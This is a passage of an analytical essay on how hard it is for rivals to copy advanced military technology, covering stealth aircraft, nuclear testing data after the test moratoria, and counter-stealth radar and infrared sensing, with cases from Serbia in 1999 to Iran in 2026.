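They call the first requirement *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past experience that let a country use foreign technology. In the First World War, car makers could move into aircraft and tanks because they used similar tools and methods. Today the machine tools for military jet engines are more precise than any commercial company needs, so a strong car industry helps much less. Japan was a leader in civilian high technology and had decades of experience building American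 weapons under licence. Its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, still cost at least twice as much as the original and was no better, according to an assessment the Gillis quote.

Their second point is that the knowledge now belongs to organizations more than to individuals. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single defector from a project as large as the F-35 can describe only a small part of it, whereas in the 1940s Fuchs alone could describe most of the plutonium bomb.

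The theory rests on a large increase in complexity:

| | Earlier aircraft | Later aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in a combat aircraft | hundreds (1930s) | 300,000 (2010s) |
| Lines of software | 1,000 (F-4, 1958) | 5.6 million (F-35, 2015) |

The Gillis write that the possible incompatibilities grow "exponentially" with complexity, but they don't derive that rate. A simple way to estimate the growth is to count the pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. An aircraft with $n$ parts has

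$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is about 125,000 for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. The number of parts has grown 600-fold and the number of pairs about 360,000-fold. That is enormous, but it is growth with the square of the number of parts, which is slower than exponential. Most of those pairs also never affect each other, because designers divide an aircraft into systems with limited connections. The integration problem has certainly become harder, but a count of parts can't tell us how much harder.

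Software fits the theory less well than hardware does, because a thief can copy a program exactly, which is impossible with a welder's skill. The Gillis argue that flight software works only when it matches the sensors, engines and shape of a particular aircraft. That explains why stolen F-35 code would not fly a J-20. But Chinese engineers could still learn a great deal by reading the code, especially if they have already written flight software of their own.

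### The battleship and the fighter

The Gillis chose to compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought with China's response to the F-22 because China seemed to have most of the advantages:

- Germany's economy grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916, while China's grew more than thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017.
- German defence spending doubled over the same period, and China's rose about tenfold.
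- China had foreign investment, joint ventures and large-scale espionage, while Germany had limited access to British know-how and made little use of it.

Germany matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, even though its own leaders slowed the work. The navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the building programme, worried about the expense and held back research on turbines and long-range guns. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent. China, by contrast, had worked on a stealth fighter for about twenty years when the Gillis wrote their article and, in their view, had not matched the F-22.

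The comparison supports their theory less if we also consider how long the leaders took. Britain started designing the Dreadnought around the end of 1904 and had it in service two years later. In 1986 the US Air Force awarded the contracts for the competing designs that led to the F-22, which entered service in 2005.

| | Leader's development time | Rival's matching time | Rival's time divided by leader's |
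|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | 2 years | 3–5 years | 1.5–2.5 |
| F-22, if the J-20 is comparable | 19 years | about 18 years | about 1 |
| F-22, if it is not | 19 years | at least 27 years by 2026 | at least 1.4 |

If the J-20 is comparable to the F-22, China therefore did better than Germany relative to the leader. Even if it isn't, China's ratio is so far no worse than Germany's, though it is still rising. Much of the contrast in the Gillis' cases arises because advanced weapons now take everyone longer to develop. This comparison also has a weakness, because Britain had decades of experience building battleships before those two years, just as Lockheed had built earlier stealth aircraft before the F-22.

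But the figures also support part of the Gillis' argument. A country that could copy easily should take much less time than the inventor, and China seems to have needed about as long. If so, the "advantage of backwardness" was small, though that is far from showing that a determined rival can't catch up.

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in International Security. The Gillis had criticized Michael Horowitz, among others, for writing that copying specific technologies is not difficult. His adoption capacity theory stresses money and organization instead. The two positions overlap on stealth fighters because the specialized factories the Gillis emphasize are also expensive. They differ over a rich country with a flexible air force but no experience of building advanced aircraft. Horowitz's theory suggests it could adopt stealth fighters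 fairly quickly, perhaps by buying them, while the Gillis would expect it to struggle for years if it tried to make its own.

The Gillis ask why states would innovate if copying were easy. States may do so because even a short lead is valuable. A country that expects war in five years has good reason to pay for a weapon that its rival will match in ten. The question is harder to answer for anyone who believes copying is both easy and almost immediate.

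Evidence since 2019 for the Gillis' view of China is mixed. China's growing J-20 fleet shows that it has learned to manufacture the aircraft in quantity. But in The Diplomat, the Gillis also named engines and flight software as weak points. The J-20A's continued use of older engines suggests they have been largely right about engines so far.

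## Nuclear test data after testing stopped

A rival that lacks skilled welders can train them, and one that lacks machine tools can sometimes buy them. New nuclear test data are harder to get, because the five countries that had tested most all stopped between 1990 and 1996. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these totals:

| State | Explosive tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
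| United States | 1,030 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 24 October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 3 September 2017 |
| India | 3 | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 30 May 1998 |

Some sources give 1,054 American tests because they add 24 joint tests with Britain, which are also part of Britain's 45. India and Pakistan each set off several explosions at once, and the association counts each group as one test. It leaves out a suspected 1979 explosion that independent experts think was probably an Israeli test.

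### Why a halt preserves the difference

Weapons designers now use old tests mainly to check computer simulations. A simulation contains quantities that nobody can measure exactly, so designers adjust them until it reproduces past results. If there are only a few results, designers can make even a bad simulation match them. A laboratory with a thousand tests can fit its simulation to some of them and see whether it predicts the others, while one with a few dozen has far fewer left for checking.

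The United States conducted 96 tests in 1962 alone, more than twice China's total for all years. China also learned less from each test because its instruments were cruder, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Overall, the United States conducted 23 times as many tests as China, but knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tests. If every test had repeated the same measurement, the extra tests would have cut the random error by a factor of less than five, because such errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. Real tests varied a great deal, so this is only a rough guide. Many of the American tests also involved designs that the United States no longer uses.

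Congress temporarily halted U.S. nuclear testing in 1992. The law allowed up to 15 more tests, but President Clinton decided not to conduct them. China conducted seven of its 45 tests between 1993 and 1996, after the Americans had stopped.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* reported that 35 of them had done so in November 2026. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Rombach writes that states largely observe the ban anyway. The United States interprets the treaty as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. *Subcritical* experiments, which use nuclear material but never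 start such a reaction, remain legal, and the United States has conducted 34 of them since 1992.

### How stockpile stewardship works

In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue for more tests in front of three physicists who favoured a ban. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson interviewed ten attendees, and writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that their accounts differ but all agree the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received as much money as before. The result was *stockpile stewardship*, the programme that maintains American warheads without explosive tests. It began with $4.5 billion a year, and Rombach puts its current funding at $10 billion to $16 billion.

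Miller (2025), who directed the Livermore laboratory and helped to create the programme, explains the method in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*. When inspectors find that a material in an old warhead has changed with age, scientists measure the change and experiment on the aged material. They enter the results in a simulation of the weapon, having first checked that it reproduces old tests of similar designs. The simulation predicts the loss of performance, with a range of uncertainty. The scientists compare this prediction with the *margin*, the amount of performance the weapon could lose before it failed.

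In an invented example, the margin is 30 units and ageing has reduced it by 5, give or take 10. The worst case is a loss of 15 units, and the weapon still works. If the uncertainty were 40 units, the loss could exceed the margin, and nobody could be sure the weapon would work. Old tests help to establish how large the uncertainty is, because simulation predictions can be compared with their results to see how far the predictions usually miss. A state with fewer tests may have to assume a larger uncertainty and accept a more conservative warhead to allow for it.

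Miller says expert judgement mattered just as much when the United States was still testing. It never tested any one weapon often enough to calculate its reliability statistically, and the device tested usually differed from the one in service. He says designers also had to readjust their simulations for different tests, sometimes within one family of designs. Supercomputers are now about ten million times as powerful as they were thirty years ago, and a modern simulation can match the tests of a broad category of warheads with little readjustment, though no single approach yet matches the whole record of American tests.

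Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command separately advise the president on whether the country needs a nuclear test. Internal critics and teams from another laboratory examine the designers' work beforehand. The directors and the commander have continued to conclude that a test is not technically necessary.

Mark Schneider, whose 2025 paper calling for new tests prompted Miller's reply, calls this a "quasi-political exercise" and says the laboratories have vested interests. The laboratories do depend on the programme's budget, but they defended tests just as firmly when testing was their main work. Miller told Congress in March 1992 that the country was not ready for much stricter limits on testing. So it is hard to tell how much of the laboratories' change in position came from better evidence. Miller recommends a new outside review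 with access to the classified data, since the last one reported in 1999.

### Weapons scientists without tests

Gusterson, an anthropologist, arrived in Livermore in 1987 to study the laboratory's physicists. He found that nuclear tests established the reputations of scientists as well as weapons, and that younger designers learned their work through testing. The laboratory maintained that it could not vouch for ageing weapons without testing, but within a decade its staff agreed that it could.

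Designers later told Gusterson they were very confident in the weapons because experiments, simulations and their colleagues' opinions all agreed. This is some reassurance, but people who learned from the same simulations could share the same mistake. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that a novice with a simulation program was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. Gusterson's *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) traces the withering of a field of knowledge, which he calls *involution*, through three generations of weapons scientists. Another anthropologist, Joseph Masco, describes the same scientists as gerontologists who study how warheads age. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he says this is far more challenging than designing new ones.

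The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that fuses tiny amounts of hydrogen, provided a public test of the laboratory's simulations. Its former director had predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, producing more energy than the laser puts in. That year the Department of Energy complained that the laser's shots were producing less energy than the simulations predicted. The facility reached ignition in December 2022, after years of experiments to correct the errors in the simulations. Predicting how a slightly aged copy of a tested warhead will behave should be easier than predicting ignition, which nobody had achieved before.

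### How much the old data are worth

Miller says stockpile stewardship is valid as long as changes to a warhead stay well within what the United States has already tested. That limit is becoming more important. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts 2025), Thom Mason of Los Alamos describes a move from sustaining old warheads to modernizing them, and Miller says designers are beginning to consider warheads that differ in some details from any the country has tested.

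Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who argued for a test ban when the laboratory opposed one, wanted to avoid the problem by replacing old warheads with identical copies. Gusterson says Russia's approach is closer to this. Identical copies would keep the old test results directly relevant, but they are hard to make when suppliers and processes disappear, as the loss of Fogbank showed.

People who took part in the tests are also leaving. A designer who was 30 during the last American test turned 64 in 2026. Miller says the skills for major modifications have wasted away, and he considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories.

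Faster computers could help a country with few tests, because they let it simulate the physics in more detail and with fewer approximations. But they can't reveal an effect that the programmers have left out, as the laser's long delay suggests. Laboratory experiments can reveal some of these effects, so a rival that invests in both could narrow the gap without testing. Miller says no other country has comparable facilities.

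The best evidence that a country can manage with little data comes from China. It tested a megaton hydrogen bomb within its first seven nuclear tests, whereas the United States had conducted 32 tests by the end of 1952, the year it first tested such a bomb. China had the advantage of knowing that the bomb was possible. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, a 2026 book by Harvard researcher Hui Zhang shows that by about 1990 Chinese warheads were better than most outsiders had believed.

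The amount of test data a country needs depends more on how many warhead designs it has than on how many warheads, because extra copies of a tested design raise few new questions. China now has about 600 warheads, and Rombach cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. If China only copies designs it has tested, its 45 tests may be enough, but having so few would be more of a handicap if it built new types of warhead.

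### The call to resume testing and the accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Four days earlier President Putin had claimed a successful test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, according to Russia Matters (2025). Trump gave the order to the Department of War, but *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein found it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon retreated from the announcement.

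On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports the details his colleague Christopher Yeaw later gave. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw said it was almost certainly an explosion and consistent with a nuclear test.

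The station belongs to the organization that monitors compliance with the test-ban treaty. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, said the station recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. The tremors were far smaller than that, so he said the data could not establish their cause. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for American tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

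American officials say China weakened the tremor by *decoupling*, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. Rombach reports that the Americans estimated the explosion at 10 tons of TNT. He calculates that with decoupling the true figure would be at least 200 to 400 tons, which is too large for a permitted experiment and would suggest a nuclear test. But this conclusion holds only if China used decoupling, which is part of what the accusers have to prove.

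Rombach suggests that the cavity's collapse could have caused the second tremor and says the signal does not match a natural earthquake. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that paired tremors can also be earthquakes. According to *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no convincing evidence of a nuclear explosion at the site. A secret test remains possible, and American agencies may have better evidence that they haven't released, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one took place.

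DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that the government had not decided what form any testing would take. On 30 September NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported in October that the American government had still not said whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

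International inspectors could examine Lop Nur for physical evidence, but the treaty allows such visits only after it enters into force. About 250 experts were practising an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

### Who would gain from new tests

The main argument against resuming nuclear tests is that other countries would gain proportionally more from them than the United States would. If the United States and China each conducted ten tests, the American total would grow by 1 per cent and the Chinese total by 22 per cent. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported agreement among specialists that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Russia has said it would follow. Rombach adds that the United States has the most to lose because it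 is also ahead in the experiments and simulations that replaced testing.

Supporters of testing reply that only the United States is refraining from it. DiNanno told the Senate that not testing put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage" because Russia and China were testing in secret. Both countries deny this. Supporters also worry about ageing plutonium and relying on Cold War data. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China has already reached at least near parity in nuclear weapons technology, partly because of American restraint.

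Open testing might not help the United States even if China has tested in secret. Miller says designers learn less from smaller tests. A country that hides its tests has to keep them small, and ending the moratorium would free it to conduct larger ones. Miller also doubts that a few American demonstrations would help, because they would probably work as planned and could make designers more overconfident.

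Zhang's evidence weakens arguments on both sides. If China made excellent warheads with 45 tests, the large American archive is worth less than its defenders suppose. But China would also need new tests less, so it would gain less from a return to testing. Opponents of testing have better support for their claim that China would learn more than the United States from the same number of tests than for their prediction that new tests would close the gap.

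Preparation time is another argument against a quick American test. Rombach cites a Clinton-era directive under which the United States could conduct a basic test with few instruments in six to ten months. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and tests for a new weapon up to five. A quick test would therefore give other countries a reason to resume testing long before American designers got much new data.

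## How radar and infrared sensors have eroded stealth since 1999

A stealth aircraft is useful only while sensors cannot reliably find it, whereas a warhead still works after a rival builds better ones. The first public sign that sensors might be catching up came on 27 March 1999, when Yugoslav air defences shot down an F-117 over Serbia, the first stealth aircraft lost in combat.

### The F-117 lost over Serbia

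NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia for four nights over its treatment of Kosovo. At about 8.45 that evening, several SA-3s, surface-to-air missiles of an early-1960s Soviet type, brought down the F-117 near Budanovci, northwest of Belgrade. Serbian accounts say the unit responsible was the third battery of the 250th Air Defence Missile Brigade, under Zoltán Dani, and that it searched with a P-18, a Soviet radar whose waves are about two metres long. A second radar, with waves of about three centimetres, normally guides the SA-3.

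The fullest American account comes from Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, where SEAD stands for the suppression of enemy air defences. The Air Force had not published its findings, so Lambeth, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, relied largely on press reports. He describes these American errors as alleged:

- The F-117s had flown much the same routes four nights in a row, because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia.
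- Commanders had recalled the F-16CJ fighters whose missiles home in on enemy radars.
- The nearest jamming aircraft was 80 to 100 miles away and poorly lined up with the radars it was meant to jam.
- Intelligence aircraft had lost track of the three or four missile batteries involved.
- Three long-wavelength radars were still working because earlier strikes had hit the wrong points within their sites.

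The Yugoslav crews also used their equipment well, dispersing their batteries and keeping the radars off most of the time. Iraqi crews who switched on their radars in 1991 had attracted more than 500 radar-homing missiles in the first day, and by the sixth day Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 per cent. A battery that transmits only briefly needs to know in advance where to point, and the one that shot down the F-117 had several sources of warning. Lambeth has no doubt that spotters in Italy reported the aircraft's take-off. Scattered radars probably detected it briefly on the way, and it had already dropped a bomb near Belgrade.

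The narrow airspace made turns unavoidable, and Lockheed's experts added that even an ordinary turn could raise the aircraft's radar cross-section a hundredfold or more. By the fourth-root rule, a hundredfold increase would roughly triple the distance at which a radar could detect the aircraft.

Accounts disagree about how the missile was guided in the last few seconds. According to press reports that Lambeth cites, it was not in its normal radar-guided mode, while Serbian accounts say the crew locked on with the guidance radar.

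NATO lost no other stealth aircraft in the 78-day campaign, and more losses should have followed if the battery had found a general method of shooting them down. This supports the explanation of poor planning over the common conclusion that an old missile had beaten stealth. Blaming planning also suited the Air Force, because routes are easier to change than aircraft. But even if planning was to blame, an F-117 that needed varied routes, a nearby jammer and escorts with radar-homing missiles was much less independent than it was reputed to be.

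The loss also exposed American technology to copying. Paul Kaminski, who had managed the F-117 programme in the 1970s, worried more that the wreckage would help an enemy develop its own stealth technology than that it would help one shoot down more F-117s.

### Why longer waves detect more but locate less precisely

A tilted panel reflects radar energy away like a mirror only if the waves are much shorter than the panel. Shaping works well against a three-centimetre wave, which is tiny beside a wing or a tail fin. A two-metre wave is about as long as a fin or a wingtip, so it drives currents through the whole part. The part then gives off energy in many directions, and its tilt matters much less. This resonance affects stealth fighters more than the B-2, a large flying wing with no tail and few parts of that size.

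Absorbing coatings are also less practical against long radar waves. A simple absorbing layer works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is 7.5 millimetres for three-centimetre waves and half a metre for two-metre ones. Special materials can make the layer thinner, but a coating that absorbs metre-long waves well is still too thick and heavy for most of an aircraft's surface.

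The drawback of long waves is that they spread out more. For an antenna of width $D$ and a wavelength $\lambda$, the angle of the beam in radians is roughly

$$\theta \approx \frac{\lambda}{D}$$

The table applies this to an antenna ten metres wide.

| Wavelength | Beam angle | Beam width at 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.17° | 150 m |
| 30 cm | 1.7° | 1.5 km |
| 2 m | 11.5° | 10 km |

A radar can estimate direction more precisely than this by comparing the echo's strength as the beam sweeps past. Even with a tenfold improvement, the two-metre radar would place the aircraft only to within a kilometre from side to side, while an air defence warhead has to explode within tens of metres of it. The two-metre radar would need an antenna about 670 metres wide to produce a beam as narrow as the three-centimetre radar's.

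Detecting a stealth aircraft is much easier than shooting it down. Detecting means noticing that something is there. Tracking means measuring its position often and accurately enough to predict where it will be. Hitting requires a track good enough to bring a missile close, and often a sensor in the missile that can find the target in the final seconds. Suppose a defence detects 80 per cent of stealth aircraft, tracks half of those, and hits a tenth of those it tracks. It hits 4 per cent overall. A new radar that detected every aircraft but changed nothing else would raise that only to 5 per cent.

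Long-wave radar is more useful when it also improves tracking by directing a short-wave radar to the right part of the sky. If a radar that normally searches the whole sky can concentrate on a hundredth of it, it can put a hundred times as much energy on the target. In the ideal case this triples its detection distance, much as the F-117's turn would. Together, the narrower search and the turn would strengthen the echo by a factor of 10,000, enough to cancel the reduction in radar cross-section that the stealth programme set out to achieve. Real crews would gain much less, and only for moments, but the calculation shows how several modest advantages could combine to defeat a very stealthy aircraft.

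### Separated receivers, passive radar and infrared

An ordinary radar listens from the place where it transmits. Stealth shaping takes advantage of this by sending the energy somewhere else, so a defender can put receivers somewhere else too. With the transmitter at distance $R_t$ from the aircraft and the receiver at distance $R_r$, the received power is

$$P_r \propto \frac{P_t\,\sigma_b}{R_t^2\,R_r^2}$$

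Here $\sigma_b$ is the cross-section for that pair of directions, which may be much larger than the one the designers minimized. But a faceted or carefully aligned aircraft concentrates its reflections in a few narrow directions, so each receiver gets only a brief flash as the aircraft moves. To form a track, the defender has to combine flashes from many receivers, which requires accurate timing and reliable communications.

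An aircraft that flies almost directly between the transmitter and the receiver can't avoid casting a shadow in the radio waves. For a silhouette of area $A$ that is large compared with the wavelength, the effective cross-section is approximately

$$\sigma_{\text{forward}} \approx \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2}$$

An aircraft with a silhouette of 10 square metres has a radar cross-section of about 5,000 square metres at a wavelength of half a metre when it crosses the line between transmitter and receiver, whatever its coating. But the signal's path via the aircraft is then nearly the same length as the direct path, so the radar can barely measure how far along the line the aircraft is. A fence of such radars might show that an aircraft had crossed a border without giving enough information to hit it.

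Passive radar uses separated receivers to pick up reflections of existing radio, television or mobile phone signals, so it needs no transmitter of its own. Radar-homing missiles can't find the receivers, and the F-16CJs that were absent over Serbia would have been little use against them. The defender also avoids the risk that Yugoslav crews took whenever they switched on their radars. However, broadcasters choose the power, direction and form of their signals to suit listeners rather than to track aircraft, and an attacker can bomb the masts.

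Networks of ordinary radars also help. Lambeth describes how Yugoslavia used radars in the north to track NATO aircraft and sent the data over buried cables to the south, where missile crews could prepare to fire without an active radar nearby.

Infrared sensors detect heat, which shaping an aircraft against radar doesn't hide. Stealth designers cool and shield the exhaust, but fast flight also heats the aircraft's skin. In air at −55 °C, the skin reaches about −20 °C at 0.9 times the speed of sound and up to 57 °C at 1.6 times. Since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the faster aircraft's skin gives off nearly three times as much. The heat travels only from the aircraft to the sensor, as a submarine's noise does, so cutting it a hundredfold would reduce the detection distance tenfold if the air absorbed none of it. But the skin of an aircraft in flight is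 always warmer than the surrounding air, which limits how far designers can cut the heat it gives off.

An infrared sensor gives a precise direction, so it complements long-wave radar well. Heat-seeking missiles also emit no radar signal to warn the pilot. But clouds and moisture can block infrared, and a single sensor measures distance poorly.

### Chinese counter-stealth radar

China has worked on all of these methods. Its state electronics company CETC markets two radars as able to detect stealth aircraft: the JY-27A, which uses metre-long waves, and the YLC-8B, which uses waves of tens of centimetres. A defence could use either to alert short-wave radars, fighters and missile batteries. The makers claim detection, but usually don't say how accurately the radar tracks or which aircraft they tested it against.

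In a March 2025 paper for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited by Asia Times, Eric Hundman writes that passive radars can often detect stealth aircraft and complement active radars. The institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, draws mainly on published Chinese material and has a professional interest in taking Chinese progress seriously. It also has no reason to publish the results of secret tests of American aircraft against such radars. The paper supports the general claim, but it doesn't establish how far away a Chinese network could track an F-35.

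Asia Times also reports a Chinese method that lets an aircraft search for moving targets without transmitting, which a researcher named Li called a world first. EurAsian Times' *China Touts "Revolutionary" Space-Borne Radar To Counter Stealth F-22 & B-21 Jets* describes another Chinese paper, in which researchers claim that a two-satellite radar detected stealthy objects in the air. Satellites view aircraft from above, while designers shaped stealth aircraft mainly to evade radars on the ground and in other aircraft. But with equal equipment, the echo at 500 kilometres is 10,000 times weaker than at 50, and a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view, so China would need many satellites to keep continuous watch. Publication in a scientific journal is evidence that the researchers detected something under test conditions, but it does not show that China can track American bombers this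 way.

### The B-2 strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 22 June 2025, seven B-2s dropped 14 bombs on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and all seven returned. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian fighters had not flown and that Iran's missile defences appeared not to have detected the aircraft.

The operation went very well for the B-2s, but they had much of the support that the F-117 lacked in 1999. Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences for nine days, other B-2s flew west over the Pacific as a decoy, and American fighters flew ahead of the bombers. Iran's failure to fire therefore doesn't show how a B-2 would do against an intact network that was expecting it.

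### The F-35A damaged on 19 March 2026

The United States and Israel began a longer campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) covers the campaign to the end of June. On the campaign's twentieth day, an F-35A on a combat mission over Iran had to make an emergency landing.

Captain Tim Hawkins of US Central Command, which ran the operation, confirmed that the F-35 had landed at an American base in the region. He said the pilot was in stable condition and the incident was under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF F-35 Lands After Taking Fire Over Iran; Pilot Stable* (2026) reported that he declined to say more. bne IntelliNews' *US F-35 hit by Iranian fire* (2026) reported that Central Command had confirmed the damage, but the statement it quotes covers only the landing, the pilot and the investigation.

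Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire had hit the F-35 and that shrapnel had wounded the pilot. According to the magazine, a surface-to-air missile was the most likely cause because F-35s usually fly too high for small-arms fire to reach them. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* described an unverified video that might show which air defence system Iran had used.

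Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "severely damaged" the aircraft at about 2.50 in the morning. They also called a crash very likely, according to ABNA24's *Pentagon Watchdog Confirms F-35 Damaged by ‘Enemy Fire’ Over Iran* (2026), an Iranian report, but the aircraft landed. In June 2025, Iranian media had also claimed that several Israeli F-35s were shot down, without producing convincing wreckage, so Iranian claims about stealth aircraft need independent support.

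In this case some support came in September, when the inspector general published the first report on the war. JNS's *Iran war cost $33 billion as of late June* says the report lists an F-35 among the damaged or destroyed aircraft, and ABNA24 says the report attributes the damage to "enemy fire". Iran almost certainly hit the aircraft. But as of early October 2026 the military does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so the weapon, the sensor that found the aircraft and the distance are still unknown. The implications for stealth depend heavily on whether the weapon was radar-guided or heat-seeking.

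It is also unclear whether the aircraft will fly again. Cavok Brasil's *Relatório dos EUA revela perda inédita de um F-35A em combate* (2026) says the Congressional Budget Office counted it as a combat loss. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, describes it only as damaged. Both could be right if the aircraft would cost too much to repair.

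That list has 81 aircraft lost or damaged from all causes. The F-35A is the only stealth type on it, and 45 of the aircraft are MQ-9 Reapers, slow drones with no stealth. Among non-stealth crewed combat aircraft, it records one F-15E destroyed over Iran and one A-10 that crashed after enemy fire. A Kuwaiti fighter shot down three other F-15Es by mistake.

Central Command counted about 36,000 combat sorties, according to JNS, but a fair comparison would need the number of sorties each type of aircraft flew and the defences each one met. An A-10 attacks from lower altitude and a Reaper stays in the area for hours, so both might have suffered more even if the F-35 had no stealth. One hit is also too few for a precise rate, because it is statistically compatible with an average of anywhere from almost zero to five or six hits per campaign.

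### How much advantage remains, and against whom

Stealth aircraft still had a large advantage against Iran more than forty years after the F-117 entered service. American crews flew F-35s over the country for weeks, and Iran is known to have hit one. But the advantage depended on heavy attacks on Iran's defences, and the danger remained after nearly three weeks of those attacks, when the F-35 was damaged. Countries with fewer or older sensors than Iran would probably do worse against stealth.

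China is a much harder opponent, and nobody has tested American stealth against it in combat. It can combine long-wave radars with modern missiles, infrared sensors and its own stealth fighters. Long-wave and infrared sensors threaten stealth more than improved short-wave radars do, because shaping and coatings are much less effective against long-wave radar and infrared detection. An F-35 near the Chinese coast would still be harder to track and hit than an F-15, but it would probably have less time than it had over Iran before defenders found it. The B-2 and B-21 should keep more of their advantage against long-wave radar because of their size and shape.

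An opponent can also attack what stealth aircraft depend on. An F-35 can't reach a distant target without a tanker, however hard it is to detect. A March strike damaged five KC-135 tankers on the ground in Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Iranian attacks also hit an E-3 radar aircraft there and nine attack aircraft and fighters in Jordan.

Maintenance also limits the advantage. Major General Brian Laidlaw said that the deployed aircraft had stayed highly available through intense combat "when properly resourced" (Military Times, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*, 2026). Three months earlier, government auditors had reported that readiness across the whole F-35 fleet had fallen to 25 per cent, partly because of software delays, missing parts and corrosion. In a longer war against China, a shortage of working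 aircraft could hurt the United States more than a modest improvement in Chinese radar.

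## Whether rivals could not copy or chose not to compete

The Soviet Union spent far more on detecting and shooting down American bombers than on building its own stealth aircraft. It may have been unable to copy stealth or had better uses for the money. The same doubt applies to its noisy submarines and to China's late start on stealth fighters.

The argument from difficulty is that a rival can want a weapon and still fail to make it. Its scientists may know the theory and its spies may obtain drawings, but without the factories, experienced workers or test data, its version will arrive late or perform badly. Its government has no reason to admit this and can claim it never wanted the weapon, so outsiders may think it didn't try.

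Rivals may have chosen not to compete because they faced different enemies. The United States wanted stealth because Soviet-made air defences were destroying its aircraft. The Soviet Union had little need for a bomber that could evade radar, because the United States had closed most of its own air defence missile sites by the mid-1970s. Soviet engineers also launched the first satellite and built submarines from titanium, which suggests they could do very difficult things when their government insisted.

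A rival held back by difficulty should have started early, worked hard and fallen short for years, while one that had other priorities should have started late and then succeeded quickly, perhaps in no more time than the leader took. Quick success is imperfect evidence that a rival had chosen not to compete, because a late starter has an easier task. By the time China began work on a stealth fighter, computers were much cheaper and the United States had shown that stealth worked in war, so China's success in 2016 doesn't prove that it could have succeeded in the 1980s.

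### How much of each gap came before serious effort

The table divides each fielding gap at the date the rival began a serious effort, meaning a government programme to put such a weapon into service. Research alone doesn't count. The start date for Soviet quieting is an estimate.

| Case | Fielding gap | Serious effort began | Part of the gap before that | Matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bombs | about 6 years (1945–1951) | August 1945 | almost none | about 6 years |
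| Soviet quieting, from Thresher to the Victor III | about 18 years (1960–1978) | about 1968–1972 | 8–12 years | 6–10 years |
| J-20, compared with the F-117 | 33 years (1983–2016) | about 1998 | 15 years | 18 years |
| J-20, compared with the F-22 | 11 years (2005–2016) | about 1998 | none | 18 years |
| Su-57, compared with the F-117 | 37 years (1983–2020) | 2002 | 19 years | 18 years |

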